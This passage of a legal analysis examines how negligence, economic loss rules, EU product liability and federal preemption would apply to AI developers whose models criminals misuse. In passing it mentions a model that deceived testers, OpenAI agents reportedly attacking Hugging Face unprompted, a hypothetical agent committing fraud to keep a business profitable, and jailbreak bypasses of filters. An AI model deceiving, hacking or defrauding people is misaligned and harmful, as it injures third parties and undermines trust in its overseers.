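As with a skipped test, the operator must also show that proper care would have made a difference. Suppose the developer should have used a better filter, and that filter would have had an 80 per cent chance of stopping these criminals from using the model. If the two questions are independent, the chance that the filter would have prevented the damage is 80% × 71%, or about 57 per cent. If the filter had only a 60 per cent chance of stopping them, the result would be about 43 per cent, and the claim would fail even though each step was more likely than not.

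No expert could supply numbers this exact. But the calculation shows why a developer might admit that its filter was poor and still defend the case with some confidence. A warning in a system card would help the operator only if it described how much the model improved an attacker's chances, which some tests of hacking skill are meant to measure.

### The victims' own unpatched systems

If the criminals got into the grid operator's systems through a flaw it had known about for two months, the developer would certainly point this out. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the US government also investigated Delta's meltdown and has since closed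 the inquiry.

Most states reduce a careless victim's damages by its share of the fault. Imagine that the transformers cost $40 million and a jury puts 50 per cent of the blame on the criminals, 30 per cent on the developer and 20 per cent on the operator. The result then depends on whether the state makes a defendant pay the share of a wrongdoer whom nobody can find:

- if each defendant pays only its own share: 30% × $40 million = $12 million
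- if the developer must also cover the criminals' share: 80% × $40 million = $32 million

Some states don't let a jury reduce a careless defendant's share of liability by assigning fault to a deliberate criminal. In a few states, any fault by the bank or power company could completely defeat its negligence claim.

If the developer had told grid operators about the flaw and offered them the model to help repair it, as Anthropic did for its partners in the Mythos release, an operator that ignored the offer would look careless. But repairing grid software can require shutting equipment down, so the operator might have had a good reason to wait two months. Courts would treat a slow repair before the attack differently from a slow recovery afterwards, which adds to the loss but doesn't help cause the break-in.

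### Which losses count

Assuming that the victims overcome these difficulties, the type of loss decides most of what they can recover in negligence.

| Who lost what | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bank: lost business, investigation costs, refunds to customers | Probably nothing in most states | Purely financial loss |
| Bank: wiped records | Uncertain | Courts disagree about whether data is property |
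| Bank's customers: a shop that could not take payments | Probably nothing | Purely financial loss |
| Grid operator: burnt-out transformers | Recoverable | Property damage |
| Grid operator: electricity it could not sell while replacing them | Recoverable | Follows from damage to its own property |
| Factory: a furnace ruined when the power failed | Possibly recoverable | Property damage, but a court might limit claims as in *Strauss* |
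| Patient: death when a ventilator stopped | Possibly recoverable | The most serious type of harm, with the same limit |
| City: police overtime and lost taxes | Probably nothing | *Koch* |

The bank would focus mainly on the wiped records. Courts have discussed whether data is property mostly in insurance cases. A federal court in Arizona decided in 2000 that a computer suffered physical damage when it lost its programming, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property. If the bank persuades a court that data is property, it can also claim the business it lost because of the damage, which might be worth far more than the cost of restoring the files.

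The bank's customers may not need to sue the developer for their stolen money, because federal law makes banks refund many unauthorised payments from consumers' accounts. The bank then bears the loss. Business customers have less protection, and a shop that lost four days of card sales would have no refund to claim.

The rule can also produce odd results for power companies. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down a major US fuel pipeline for several days after hackers attacked its business computers, to stop the attack from spreading to the equipment that ran the pipeline. A power company that similarly acts in time to save its equipment may have only financial losses, so it could recover less than one that fails to act and loses its transformers. The company that acted would argue that the developer should pay for a reasonable effort to prevent physical damage, and a sensible court might agree.

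### Ramakrishnan's case for a wider duty

Ramakrishnan thinks the economic loss rule leaves some victims of AI without a fair remedy. He imagines a user telling an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, which the agent does by defrauding an innocent person whom nobody intended to harm. He thinks the victim should be able to sue the developer if it carelessly failed to test whether the agent would commit fraud, but the present rule bars the claim because the loss is purely financial.

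He shows how strange this is by comparing the agent to a stock trader's parrot that escapes and starts saying plausible things about the markets. A listener who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader. The law has no good way to distinguish the parrot from the fraudulent agent, although most people would see an enormous difference.

Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to create and release AI agents that behave in ways that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did the same. He argues that developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and that people who deal with AI agents may depend heavily on the developer's care. He also argues that a developer is more closely connected to an agent's fraud than an employer is to an employee's, because the developer made the agent and its tendencies. In *Moore Charitable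 Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for poor supervision because it knew or should have known that its employee might commit fraud.

The developer's warnings would be especially useful evidence under this duty. A system card reporting that a model deceived its testers is like an employee's disciplinary record, and the developer would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect dishonesty.

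The proposal might also cover hacking. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this idea well, because nobody had told them to attack the company.

But it would help the bank in the invented case much less, because criminals had told the model to break in. Ramakrishnan does not want a general duty to avoid helping other people commit fraud. If a programmer teaches a young person to code and the student later commits fraud online, the victims should not normally be able to sue the teacher. The distinction will be hard to apply when a criminal asks for a theft in a single sentence and an agent chooses the bank, finds the flaw and takes the money.

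The best argument against the proposal is that legislatures are better placed than courts to make this change. In *Schnuck*, the Seventh Circuit noted that Minnesota, Nevada and Washington had passed laws on who pays for stolen card data, and it inferred that Missouri had chosen not to go as far. A legislature can also cap liability or require insurance, which a judge deciding one case cannot easily do. An AI agent that cheats millions of people out of small amounts could create the unlimited liability that the economic loss rule exists to prevent. Ramakrishnan takes this worry seriously, and is less sure that the duty should extend to victims who unreasonably believed the agent.

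His argument is much stronger for an individual than for a bank. A pensioner tricked out of her savings by an AI agent could not have negotiated with the developer and probably has no insurance against the loss. A bank employs security staff, buys insurance and may well have a contract with the developer. A court that accepted the wider duty would probably apply it first to individuals like the pensioner.

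### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives individuals broad rights to compensation but excludes most business losses. It expressly covers software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A model already on sale in the EU before that date generally stays under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

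The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals, and those who take over their claims, can use it. They can claim for:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes
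- destroyed or corrupted data that they do not use for professional purposes

Purely financial loss is not covered on its own. In the hypothetical case, the patient's family could claim, and so could a household that lost frozen food or family photographs. The bank could not claim, and neither could the grid operator, even for its transformers. Both would have to rely on national law, and French courts compensate purely financial loss in ordinary negligence claims more readily than German courts do.

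The directive spares the people it covers some of the difficulties of an American lawsuit. A developer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by pointing to a criminal's part in the harm, but it can by showing that the injured person was also at fault. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

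A published warning has its greatest effect on the defence that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A manufacturer can escape liability on this ground unless the country concerned has removed the defence. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, a 1997 case about the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice explained that the test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the particular manufacturer knew. A rival's system card describing the same weakness could therefore defeat the defence. The new directive also counts knowledge gained while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers cannot rely only on what was known at launch.

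A general warning about criminals would prove as little in Europe as in an American court, because it does not show that anyone could have discovered a flaw in a particular filter. A developer also cannot escape liability by listing everything that might go wrong, because a warning cannot by itself make an unsafe product safe.

A harder case is a danger the company knows about but cannot remove. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. The manufacturer argued that no available inspection could find every such crack, but the court held that the defence did not cover a known danger merely because it was unavoidable. On that reasoning, Anthropic could not use the defence for universal jailbreaks after writing that it probably could not prevent them all. A claimant would still have to prove that a model with such a weakness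 was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

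## Drugs and medical devices: when federal approval blocks a lawsuit

If the government had approved a model, its developer might have a defence even if its own warnings prove that it knew of the danger. American law already gives some companies this protection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves both drugs and medical devices, but a patient hurt by a fully reviewed heart device usually cannot sue its maker over the design, while a patient hurt by a drug often can.

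The difference comes from preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Most injury claims rest on state law, and under the US Constitution federal law prevails when the two conflict. Congress can say in a statute that it displaces state law, which lawyers call express preemption. Without such a clause, a court can still find preemption if the company could not have obeyed both laws, or if the state claim would obstruct Congress's goals. If the company wins on preemption, the claim fails even if the company was careless, and a jury may never see its memos.

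### Riegel v. Medtronic

In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor used a balloon catheter to widen a blocked artery in his heart. The label said not to use it in arteries as hardened as Riegel's, or to inflate it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed life support and emergency surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic, which made the catheter, over its design, labelling and manufacture.

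The U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Medtronic in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). A 1976 statute bars states from imposing any requirement on the safety or effectiveness of a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Justice Antonin Scalia found that the FDA had imposed requirements on the catheter, because Medtronic could sell it only in the form the agency had approved. He thought New York's tort law also imposed requirements, since a jury that awards damages for a dangerous design is in effect telling the company to use another one.

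The answer to the first question depended on how the FDA had reviewed the device. The catheter had received premarket approval, a process in which the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The manufacturer submits its safety studies, a full description of the device and how it is made, and the proposed label. The agency then weighs the likely benefits against the risks. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety.

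Most new devices get a much lighter review, in which the FDA checks only that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In 2005 it cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32, or about 1 per cent of the total. The Court had already held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the lighter review did not block an injury suit, because in that review the FDA assessed equivalence rather than safety.

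Even premarket approval doesn't protect a company that breaks the FDA's rules. If Medtronic had made the catheter differently from the approved specification, New York law could have allowed damages, because it would have required nothing more than federal law did. The Riegels made this argument too late for the Court to consider it.

### Wyeth v. Levine

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into a vein. Some of it reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned of gangrene if the drug entered an artery, but it did not specifically warn that direct injection was riskier than a drip, which almost eliminates the danger. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

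In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of its label blocked the lawsuit, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Levine. Justice John Paul Stevens noted that Congress had written a preemption clause for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. Wyeth also could have obeyed both federal and state law, because an FDA regulation let it strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards.

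The FDA also had not decided that the existing warning was enough. It had corresponded with Wyeth about the label on and off for 17 years, but the trial judge found no evidence that the agency or the company had given more than "passing attention" to the choice between direct injection and a drip. Levine had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections.

The FDA had announced in 2006 that its approval of a drug label displaced conflicting state law. Stevens gave the announcement no weight because the agency had reversed its long-standing position without a good explanation or a chance for the states to comment. If an official assured an AI developer that federal review displaced state law, that assurance would probably not help the developer much in court without a statute or binding rule to the same effect.

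### Why the two companies got different results

| | Medtronic's catheter | Wyeth's drug |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Forbids additional state requirements | No such clause for prescription drugs |
| Review | A detailed review of this device | An approved label, but little attention to the danger that injured Levine |
| Stronger warning | Needed the FDA's permission | Wyeth could add one by itself |
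| Result | No claim over the approved design or label | Levine kept her award |

The wording of the statute is probably the main reason only device makers are protected from lawsuits. The depth of FDA review can't explain the difference by itself, because, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in her *Riegel* dissent, the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices.

A case can also depend on whether the company was free to change its warning. Generic drug manufacturers have to copy the brand-name label, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue them for failing to strengthen it. As a result, if two patients took the same drug with the same inadequate warning, only the one whose pharmacist supplied the brand-name version could sue over the label.

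A federal rule can sometimes block a suit even when no preemption clause bars it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints to encourage a mix. The Supreme Court blocked a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag because it would have defeated that plan. If an AI regulator deliberately allowed several kinds of safeguards, that might similarly protect a developer from a claim that it should have chosen a different one.

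If a regulator left AI developers free to change their safeguards, they would be in a similar position to Wyeth and could not easily claim that the approval had prevented them from making changes. Requiring permission for every change would strengthen their legal defence but slow repairs. Under that rule, Anthropic might have had to wait for an official's approval before adding the classifier that blocked the bypass Amazon reported in June 2026.

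### Merck v. Albrecht

Merck's drug Fosamax treats osteoporosis by slowing the breakdown of old bone. In internal discussions in 1990 and 1991, Merck's scientists worried that it might also stop tiny cracks in bone from healing. Merck told the FDA about this theoretical risk, and in 1995 the agency approved a label that did not mention it. Some patients later broke their thighbones without any serious accident. One 70-year-old woman was turning to unlock her front door when she heard a popping sound and her leg gave way.

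In 2008 Merck asked the FDA for permission to warn of "stress fractures". The agency refused, calling Merck's justification "inadequate", and invited the company to try again, but Merck withdrew the application. In 2011 the FDA ordered a warning about the thighbone fractures. More than 500 patients sued Merck for not warning of these fractures earlier, and Merck argued that the 2008 refusal proved the FDA would not have allowed a warning.

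The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), said that a company making this argument has to show two things:

- it "fully informed" the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required
- the FDA then told the company that it would not approve that warning

A judge decides whether the company has shown this, and only agency action with legal force counts. The justices left it to the lower courts to apply the test to Merck.

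The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) thought Merck had passed the preemption test, since it asked for a label that disclosed the risk and the FDA refused. But a federal appeals court ruled against the company in 2024. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test* explains that the refusal letter was ambiguous, because the FDA might have doubted the evidence or might only have thought "stress fractures" was the wrong description. The agency later said that doctors would take the term to mean a minor injury. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, which covers 1,046 cases, according to Mealey's' *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025).

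Merck's early internal worries did not undermine its claim that it had fully informed the regulator, because it had passed them on. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer's memo. Suppose an engineer writes that a filter misses one attack in five. If the company keeps the memo to itself, a plaintiff can use it to prove notice and to show that the company did not fully inform the regulator. If the company sends the regulator the memo before approval, the memo still proves notice but also supports the company's claim of full disclosure. A general remark to officials that AI could be dangerous would not support that claim, just as Merck's request to warn of the wrong kind of fracture did not.

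### Monsanto v. Durnell

John Durnell, a Missouri man, blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. Monsanto, which makes Roundup, and its owner Bayer deny any link. Durnell won $1.25 million on the ground that the label should have carried a cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one.

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the award 7–2, as Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh held that the EPA's decision that the label did not need a cancer warning was itself a federal requirement, and Durnell's claim would have added to it.

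Several courts had previously allowed such suits, including two federal appeals courts and the state courts of California and Oregon, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2026). The plaintiffs argued that federal law already prohibits pesticide labels without adequate warnings, so a state that demanded an adequate warning added no new requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed in her dissent, which Justice Neil Gorsuch joined. Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell Common Sense Sound Science Prevail at Last* (2026) calls this argument simplistic, because the EPA regulates pesticide warnings product by product. Kavanaugh also objected that Jackson's reading would expose manufacturers to huge liability "for doing what EPA required them to do" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts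 State Law Failure-to-Warn Claims*).

The ruling makes an agency's decision not to require a warning much more valuable to a company. The law firm Wiley, in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), describes the ruling as covering health warnings that the EPA found unnecessary after assessing data on the product. On that reading, though, the ruling would not help a company whose regulator had never examined the danger.

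Other claims may also survive, including defective design, negligent testing and fraud, according to Bergeson & Campbell, another law firm. The device statute protects manufacturers more broadly because it covers safety and effectiveness, not just labels. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists negligent design and testing among the claims that premarket approval can block. If Congress copied the pesticide clause for AI, a developer could stop a claim that its approved system card should have said more, but victims of an attack could still argue that the developer's filter was badly designed. A clause like the one for devices could block both claims.

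It is uncertain how far the reasoning will spread. The law firm Dechert expects it to reach over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which have similar clauses. That may overestimate its reach in injury suits, because Stevens observed in *Wyeth* that Congress had expressly preserved product liability claims over over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics.

### Approval as evidence of care

If federal law doesn't preempt a lawsuit, the company can still raise the regulatory compliance defence, which argues that meeting a regulator's requirements is evidence, or even conclusive proof, that it was careful. In most states, as Ginsburg noted, compliance is only one factor for the jury to consider. The judge at Levine's trial told jurors that they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that it did not prove the warning was adequate, and they found Wyeth negligent.

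Courts treat approval roughly as they treat industry practice, as helpful evidence that may reflect a low standard. Its weight should depend on what the regulator examined and what the company disclosed. Texas has put both points into a statute, which presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question. The injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld relevant information.

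This defence is much weaker than preemption, as a hypothetical case shows. A federal agency approves a model after reading that its filter misses one attack in five. An attacker then gets past the filter and damages a power grid. If federal law preempts the claim, the judge dismisses it. Otherwise, the jurors hear about both the approval and the filter. They might conclude that experts thought the risk acceptable, or they might learn that the developer had nearly finished a better filter and never told the agency.

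Approval would probably help more against punitive damages, since it is hard to call a company indifferent if it showed a regulator its worst test results. New Jersey generally bars punitive damages over FDA-approved drugs unless the manufacturer knowingly withheld or misrepresented information.

### When approval would protect an AI developer

Together, the cases suggest four conditions for a developer that wants to rely on government approval. The examples in this table are invented.

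| Condition | Would help the developer | Would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A binding requirement | A licence to release the model only with the approved safeguards | An official's comment that the test results looked good |
| A statute that displaces state law | A clause forbidding states to add safety requirements | A statute that merely sets up the review |
| Full disclosure to the agency | All relevant tests, including the memo on the weak filter | A system card that leaves out the memo |
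| A review of the risk that later materialised | The agency tested attacks on grid software and accepted the results | The agency tested only for help with biological weapons |

A developer that met all four conditions would have a very strong defence, although courts do not always require all four. A broad preemption clause protected Medtronic, so it did not have to prove that the FDA had considered the exact way its catheter failed. The last two conditions matter most when a company has no such clause and must show that federal law stopped it from doing what the state required.

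The approval also has to cover the model the developer released. A company that switched off an approved filter to make its model faster would have broken the terms of its licence, and victims could sue over that even if the statute protected developers as strongly as the one for devices protects manufacturers. Frequent updates would cause similar disputes, because a licence granted in April may not cover a model retrained by December.

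### Who bears the loss, and whether that is justified

Preemption ends the company's liability without shifting it to anyone else. The device statute gave injured patients no federal claim for compensation, and Justice Ginsburg doubted that Congress would have taken away their state claims without saying so. Durnell lost his award, but the EPA did not become liable for it. A suit against the agency would face separate obstacles.

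A victim may be able to recover compensation from someone else, as Levine did when the clinic settled with her. That would be less likely after a cyberattack by criminals nobody can find. If federal law preempted the claim in the earlier example of the burnt-out transformers, the grid operator or its insurer would have to absorb the developer's $12 million share too.

The main argument for accepting this result is that an expert agency can judge a product better than a jury. Scalia shared Easterbrook's worry that jurors never meet the people a product has saved. A manufacturer also can't easily sell 50 versions of a catheter to satisfy 50 states. Stronger warnings aren't always better, and the FDA tries to keep speculative risks off drug labels because they can distract doctors from serious ones or discourage them from using a good drug. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result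 in *Wyeth*, mentioned the concern that lawsuits can make drugs too expensive for some of the people who need them.

An agency's judgement can go out of date. The FDA first approved injectable Phenergan in 1955, and by the time of Levine's case the agency was responsible for 11,000 drugs. Stevens cited several studies that had found its resources inadequate. He thought lawsuits uncovered dangers and gave companies a reason to report them promptly. The FDA later required a stronger warning for Phenergan, and Pink Sheet's *FDA Bolsters Warning On Phenergan Labeling At Urging Of Plaintiff's Attorney* credits a plaintiff's lawyer with pressing for it. AI models change much faster than drugs, so a review of a model could be out of date within months.

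An agency may also have decided without data that the company withheld. Victims can do little about this except rely on the agency to discover the deception and act on it, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that federal law preempts state claims that a company defrauded the FDA. Preemption is therefore easiest to defend when the agency had all the evidence and examined the danger that later hurt someone, and much harder to defend when it approved the product without considering that danger.

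Before the Supreme Court ruled in Durnell's case, Bayer asked legislatures across the country to pass bills protecting pesticide makers whose labels the EPA had approved. Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site critical of the ruling, reports that most of these bills stalled because members of both parties worried about ending state injury claims.

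## Vaccines, aircraft and nuclear power: when the government pays, and when nobody does

A victim who loses a claim against a manufacturer because of preemption will usually also lose a claim against the agency that approved the product. Approval by itself almost never shifts a manufacturer's liability to the government, although Congress has sometimes shifted the cost by statute.

### Suing the regulator

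Nobody can sue the US government for money without its consent. Congress gave a general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence roughly as a private person would be under state law. A judge decides these cases without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The victim must file a claim with the agency involved before going to court, and missing the deadline can end the case for good, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Torts and Part 9*.

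The Act's most important exception here is the discretionary function exception, which protects officials' policy judgements, even foolish ones, from lawsuits "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

In July 1973 a fire started in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and the families sued the US government, arguing that its officials had certified the 707 even though a regulation required the bin for used towels to be able to contain a fire, and the 707's bin could not. In a companion case about an air taxi that caught fire near Las Vegas, a trial judge had already found the government negligent for approving a badly installed cabin heater.

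The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both claims in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). The manufacturer was responsible for ensuring that its aircraft met the rules, and the FAA, with fewer than 400 engineers, only made spot checks. Deciding how to use those engineers meant balancing safety against cost, and the court did not want judges to second-guess that choice in a damages suit. The exception also protected the staff who did the spot checks. An AI agency that relied mainly on developers' own tests would be in much the same position.

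Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine in May 1979. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a machine. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required, and had knowingly released a batch that failed safety standards. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead. It asked two questions:

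- Did the official have a choice, or did a statute, regulation or agency policy dictate what to do?
- If there was a choice, did it call for a judgement about public policy?

The exception applies only if the official had a choice of that kind. Agency officials could not choose to do without the required data, so the exception did not cover that allegation. The court also rejected the government's argument that the exception protects everything a regulator does.

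The government had already lost a similar case, *Griffin v. United States*. According to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), the court held it liable because officials had released polio vaccine that did not meet their own standards. The manufacturer settled, so the regulator's liability added to the company's rather than replacing it.

Claims like these became harder in 1991, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Gaubert*. Regulators had closely supervised a struggling savings bank, and its former chairman sued for $100 million over their advice. The court held that the discretionary function exception can cover day-to-day supervision as well as broad policy decisions, and that when rules give officials discretion, courts should presume they use it for policy reasons. An AI agency whose staff suggested changes to a model's safeguards could rely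 on that decision.

The following examples imagine an agency that must approve frontier models, and an attacker who later uses an approved model against a power grid.

| What the agency did | Could the victims sue the government? |
|---|---|
| Tested only a few models because it had few staff | Probably not, as in *Varig* |
| Read that the filter missed one attack in five and accepted the risk | Probably not, because this is a policy judgement |
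| Approved the model without the hacking tests that the statute required | Possibly, as in *Berkovitz* |
| Confused the results of two models | Uncertain, because the mistake involved no policy |

A voluntary review would give victims even fewer grounds to sue, because officials would have few mandatory rules to break. Victims whose claims fell outside the exception would still have to show that a private inspector would be liable in the same circumstances. A bank would also face the economic loss rule again. Another exception excludes claims based on misrepresentation, which could defeat a claim by a power company that had relied on an official's statement that the model was safe.

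Private certifiers do not have this immunity. In Europe, companies called notified bodies approve many medical devices. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of a French firm that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone and then went bankrupt. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that national law decides whether a notified body must compensate patients. German courts rejected such claims, but a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. If private auditors approved AI models, victims might be able to sue the auditor as well as the developer, though the auditor would probably have much less money to compensate them.

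### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. New flight-control software could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor failed, which contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people.

FAA certification did not protect Boeing from the families' claims. Federal aviation law treats the FAA's rules as minimum standards and preserves other legal remedies. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a case about a different aircraft, a federal appeals court held that an FAA certificate does not by itself block a claim over a defective design.

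Boeing settled most of the lawsuits (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt*). In 2021 it accepted liability to the families of those killed in Ethiopia, who gave up punitive damages in return. A few families still went to trial over the amount of compensation. In May 2026 a jury awarded $49.5 million for the death of 24-year-old Samya Stumo (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old*). That August another jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee (CP24, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*). Boeing admitted full responsibility in open court in front of Ryan's widow (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

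The bargain over punitive damages probably suited Boeing, because once it had admitted liability, the families no longer needed its employees' embarrassing messages to prove fault. In one message from 2017, an employee had written that the plane was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". An AI developer with embarrassing memos might make the same offer.

Prosecutors also charged Boeing with defrauding the FAA during the certification review, FlightGlobal reports. The government dropped the case in November 2025 under a $1.1 billion agreement that required Boeing to admit conspiring to obstruct the agency, according to Flying. The judge who approved the dismissal thought the agreement failed to secure the necessary accountability. In 2026 an appeals court refused the families' request to reopen the case, The Republic reports.

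Some families also pursued claims against the FAA. Stumo's family filed one with the agency in 2019, according to *Wrongful Death Lawsuit and FAA Claim Filed*, by their lawyers, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy. Other families gave notice of a claim that July, alleging that the FAA and Boeing had conspired over the certification, according to MyNorthwest's *Families of Boeing 737 MAX crash victims file new claim against FAA* (2019).

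The discretionary function exception made these claims doubtful. The Points Guy's *Why it's unlikely the FAA will be sued for the 737 Max* describes a possible way around it. The FAA had let Boeing's employees do part of the certification work, and an appeal court had said in 2005 that the government "does not have discretion to abdicate its responsibility". But in *Varig* the Supreme Court protected the agency even though it knew that manufacturers' employees did some of this work. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), another appeal court applied the exception to an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft. Coverage of the 737 MAX cases mentions no judgment against the FAA or payment by it.

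### The swine flu vaccine

In January 1976 swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The government feared an epidemic like the one in 1918 and decided to vaccinate almost the whole population. But courts had recently held manufacturers liable for rare side effects of polio vaccine. The companies making the swine flu vaccine could not get insurance at a price they would accept, and they refused to carry the risk themselves.

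Congress solved this by making the government the only defendant. Under the *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (U.S. Congress, 1976), anyone injured by the vaccine could sue the United States on any grounds state law would have allowed against the manufacturer, including strict liability. The discretionary function exception did not apply to the manufacturers' conduct, and the Act did not cap compensation. In return, the manufacturers gave up their profit on the swine flu vaccine.

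The statute kept some of the incentive to be careful, because the government could make a manufacturer repay the compensation and legal costs if it had been negligent or had broken its contract. The public paid for side effects that nobody could have prevented.

More than 45 million people had the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. About one recipient in 100,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, although a later study put the rate at half that. By December 1978 victims had filed more than 3,000 claims for about $3.16 billion, and the government had paid a total of $36,600 on 11 of them, according to the *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* by GAO, Congress's auditor. Payments had reached about $13.2 million by October 1980, according to GAO, and more than $73 million by December 1983, according to the National Research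 Council. That was about 2 per cent of the sum claimed by 1978, and less than $2 for each person vaccinated.

The government had made many of these payments easier to get. In June 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, announced that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would not have to prove negligence. His reasons were that the government had urged people to get vaccinated and that the consent form had not mentioned this risk. The National Research Council asked why the form's warning of severe or potentially fatal reactions was not enough.

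Victims still had to prove that the vaccine had caused their illness. The government accepted that it had if the syndrome began within ten weeks of the injection, and won almost all the other cases.

Congress chose a much less generous arrangement for later emergencies. Under the PREP Act of 2005, the manufacturers of COVID-19 vaccines are generally immune from suits for damages, and people with serious injuries apply to a federal fund (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The fund received 13,333 claims in the pandemic era, according to ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*. By June 2024 it had found only 92 claims eligible, some of them from an earlier flu pandemic, and had paid 51. GAO puts total payments at roughly $6.5 million, of which about $400,000 was for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Most people who claim to have been injured have therefore borne the costs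 themselves.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, because no insurer would cover the worst accident a reactor might have. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance with a government promise of another $500 million, and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry.

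Compensation for an accident at a large commercial reactor now comes from two sources:

- the operator's own insurance: $500 million
- a pool to which every operator contributes after the accident: up to about $166 million for each of roughly 95 reactors, or $15.8 billion

Victims can therefore share about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if that runs out, but nobody has to pay it. An accident could exceed the limit, since compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American fund.

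In exchange for the cap, victims get some advantages over an ordinary lawsuit. The insurance covers anyone who is legally responsible, including the reactor's suppliers, so victims need not work out whose insurer should pay. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up most of its defences, and victims do not have to prove carelessness. The Supreme Court upheld the original $560 million cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) because it thought a guaranteed fund was a fair substitute for the right to sue a company that might go bankrupt.

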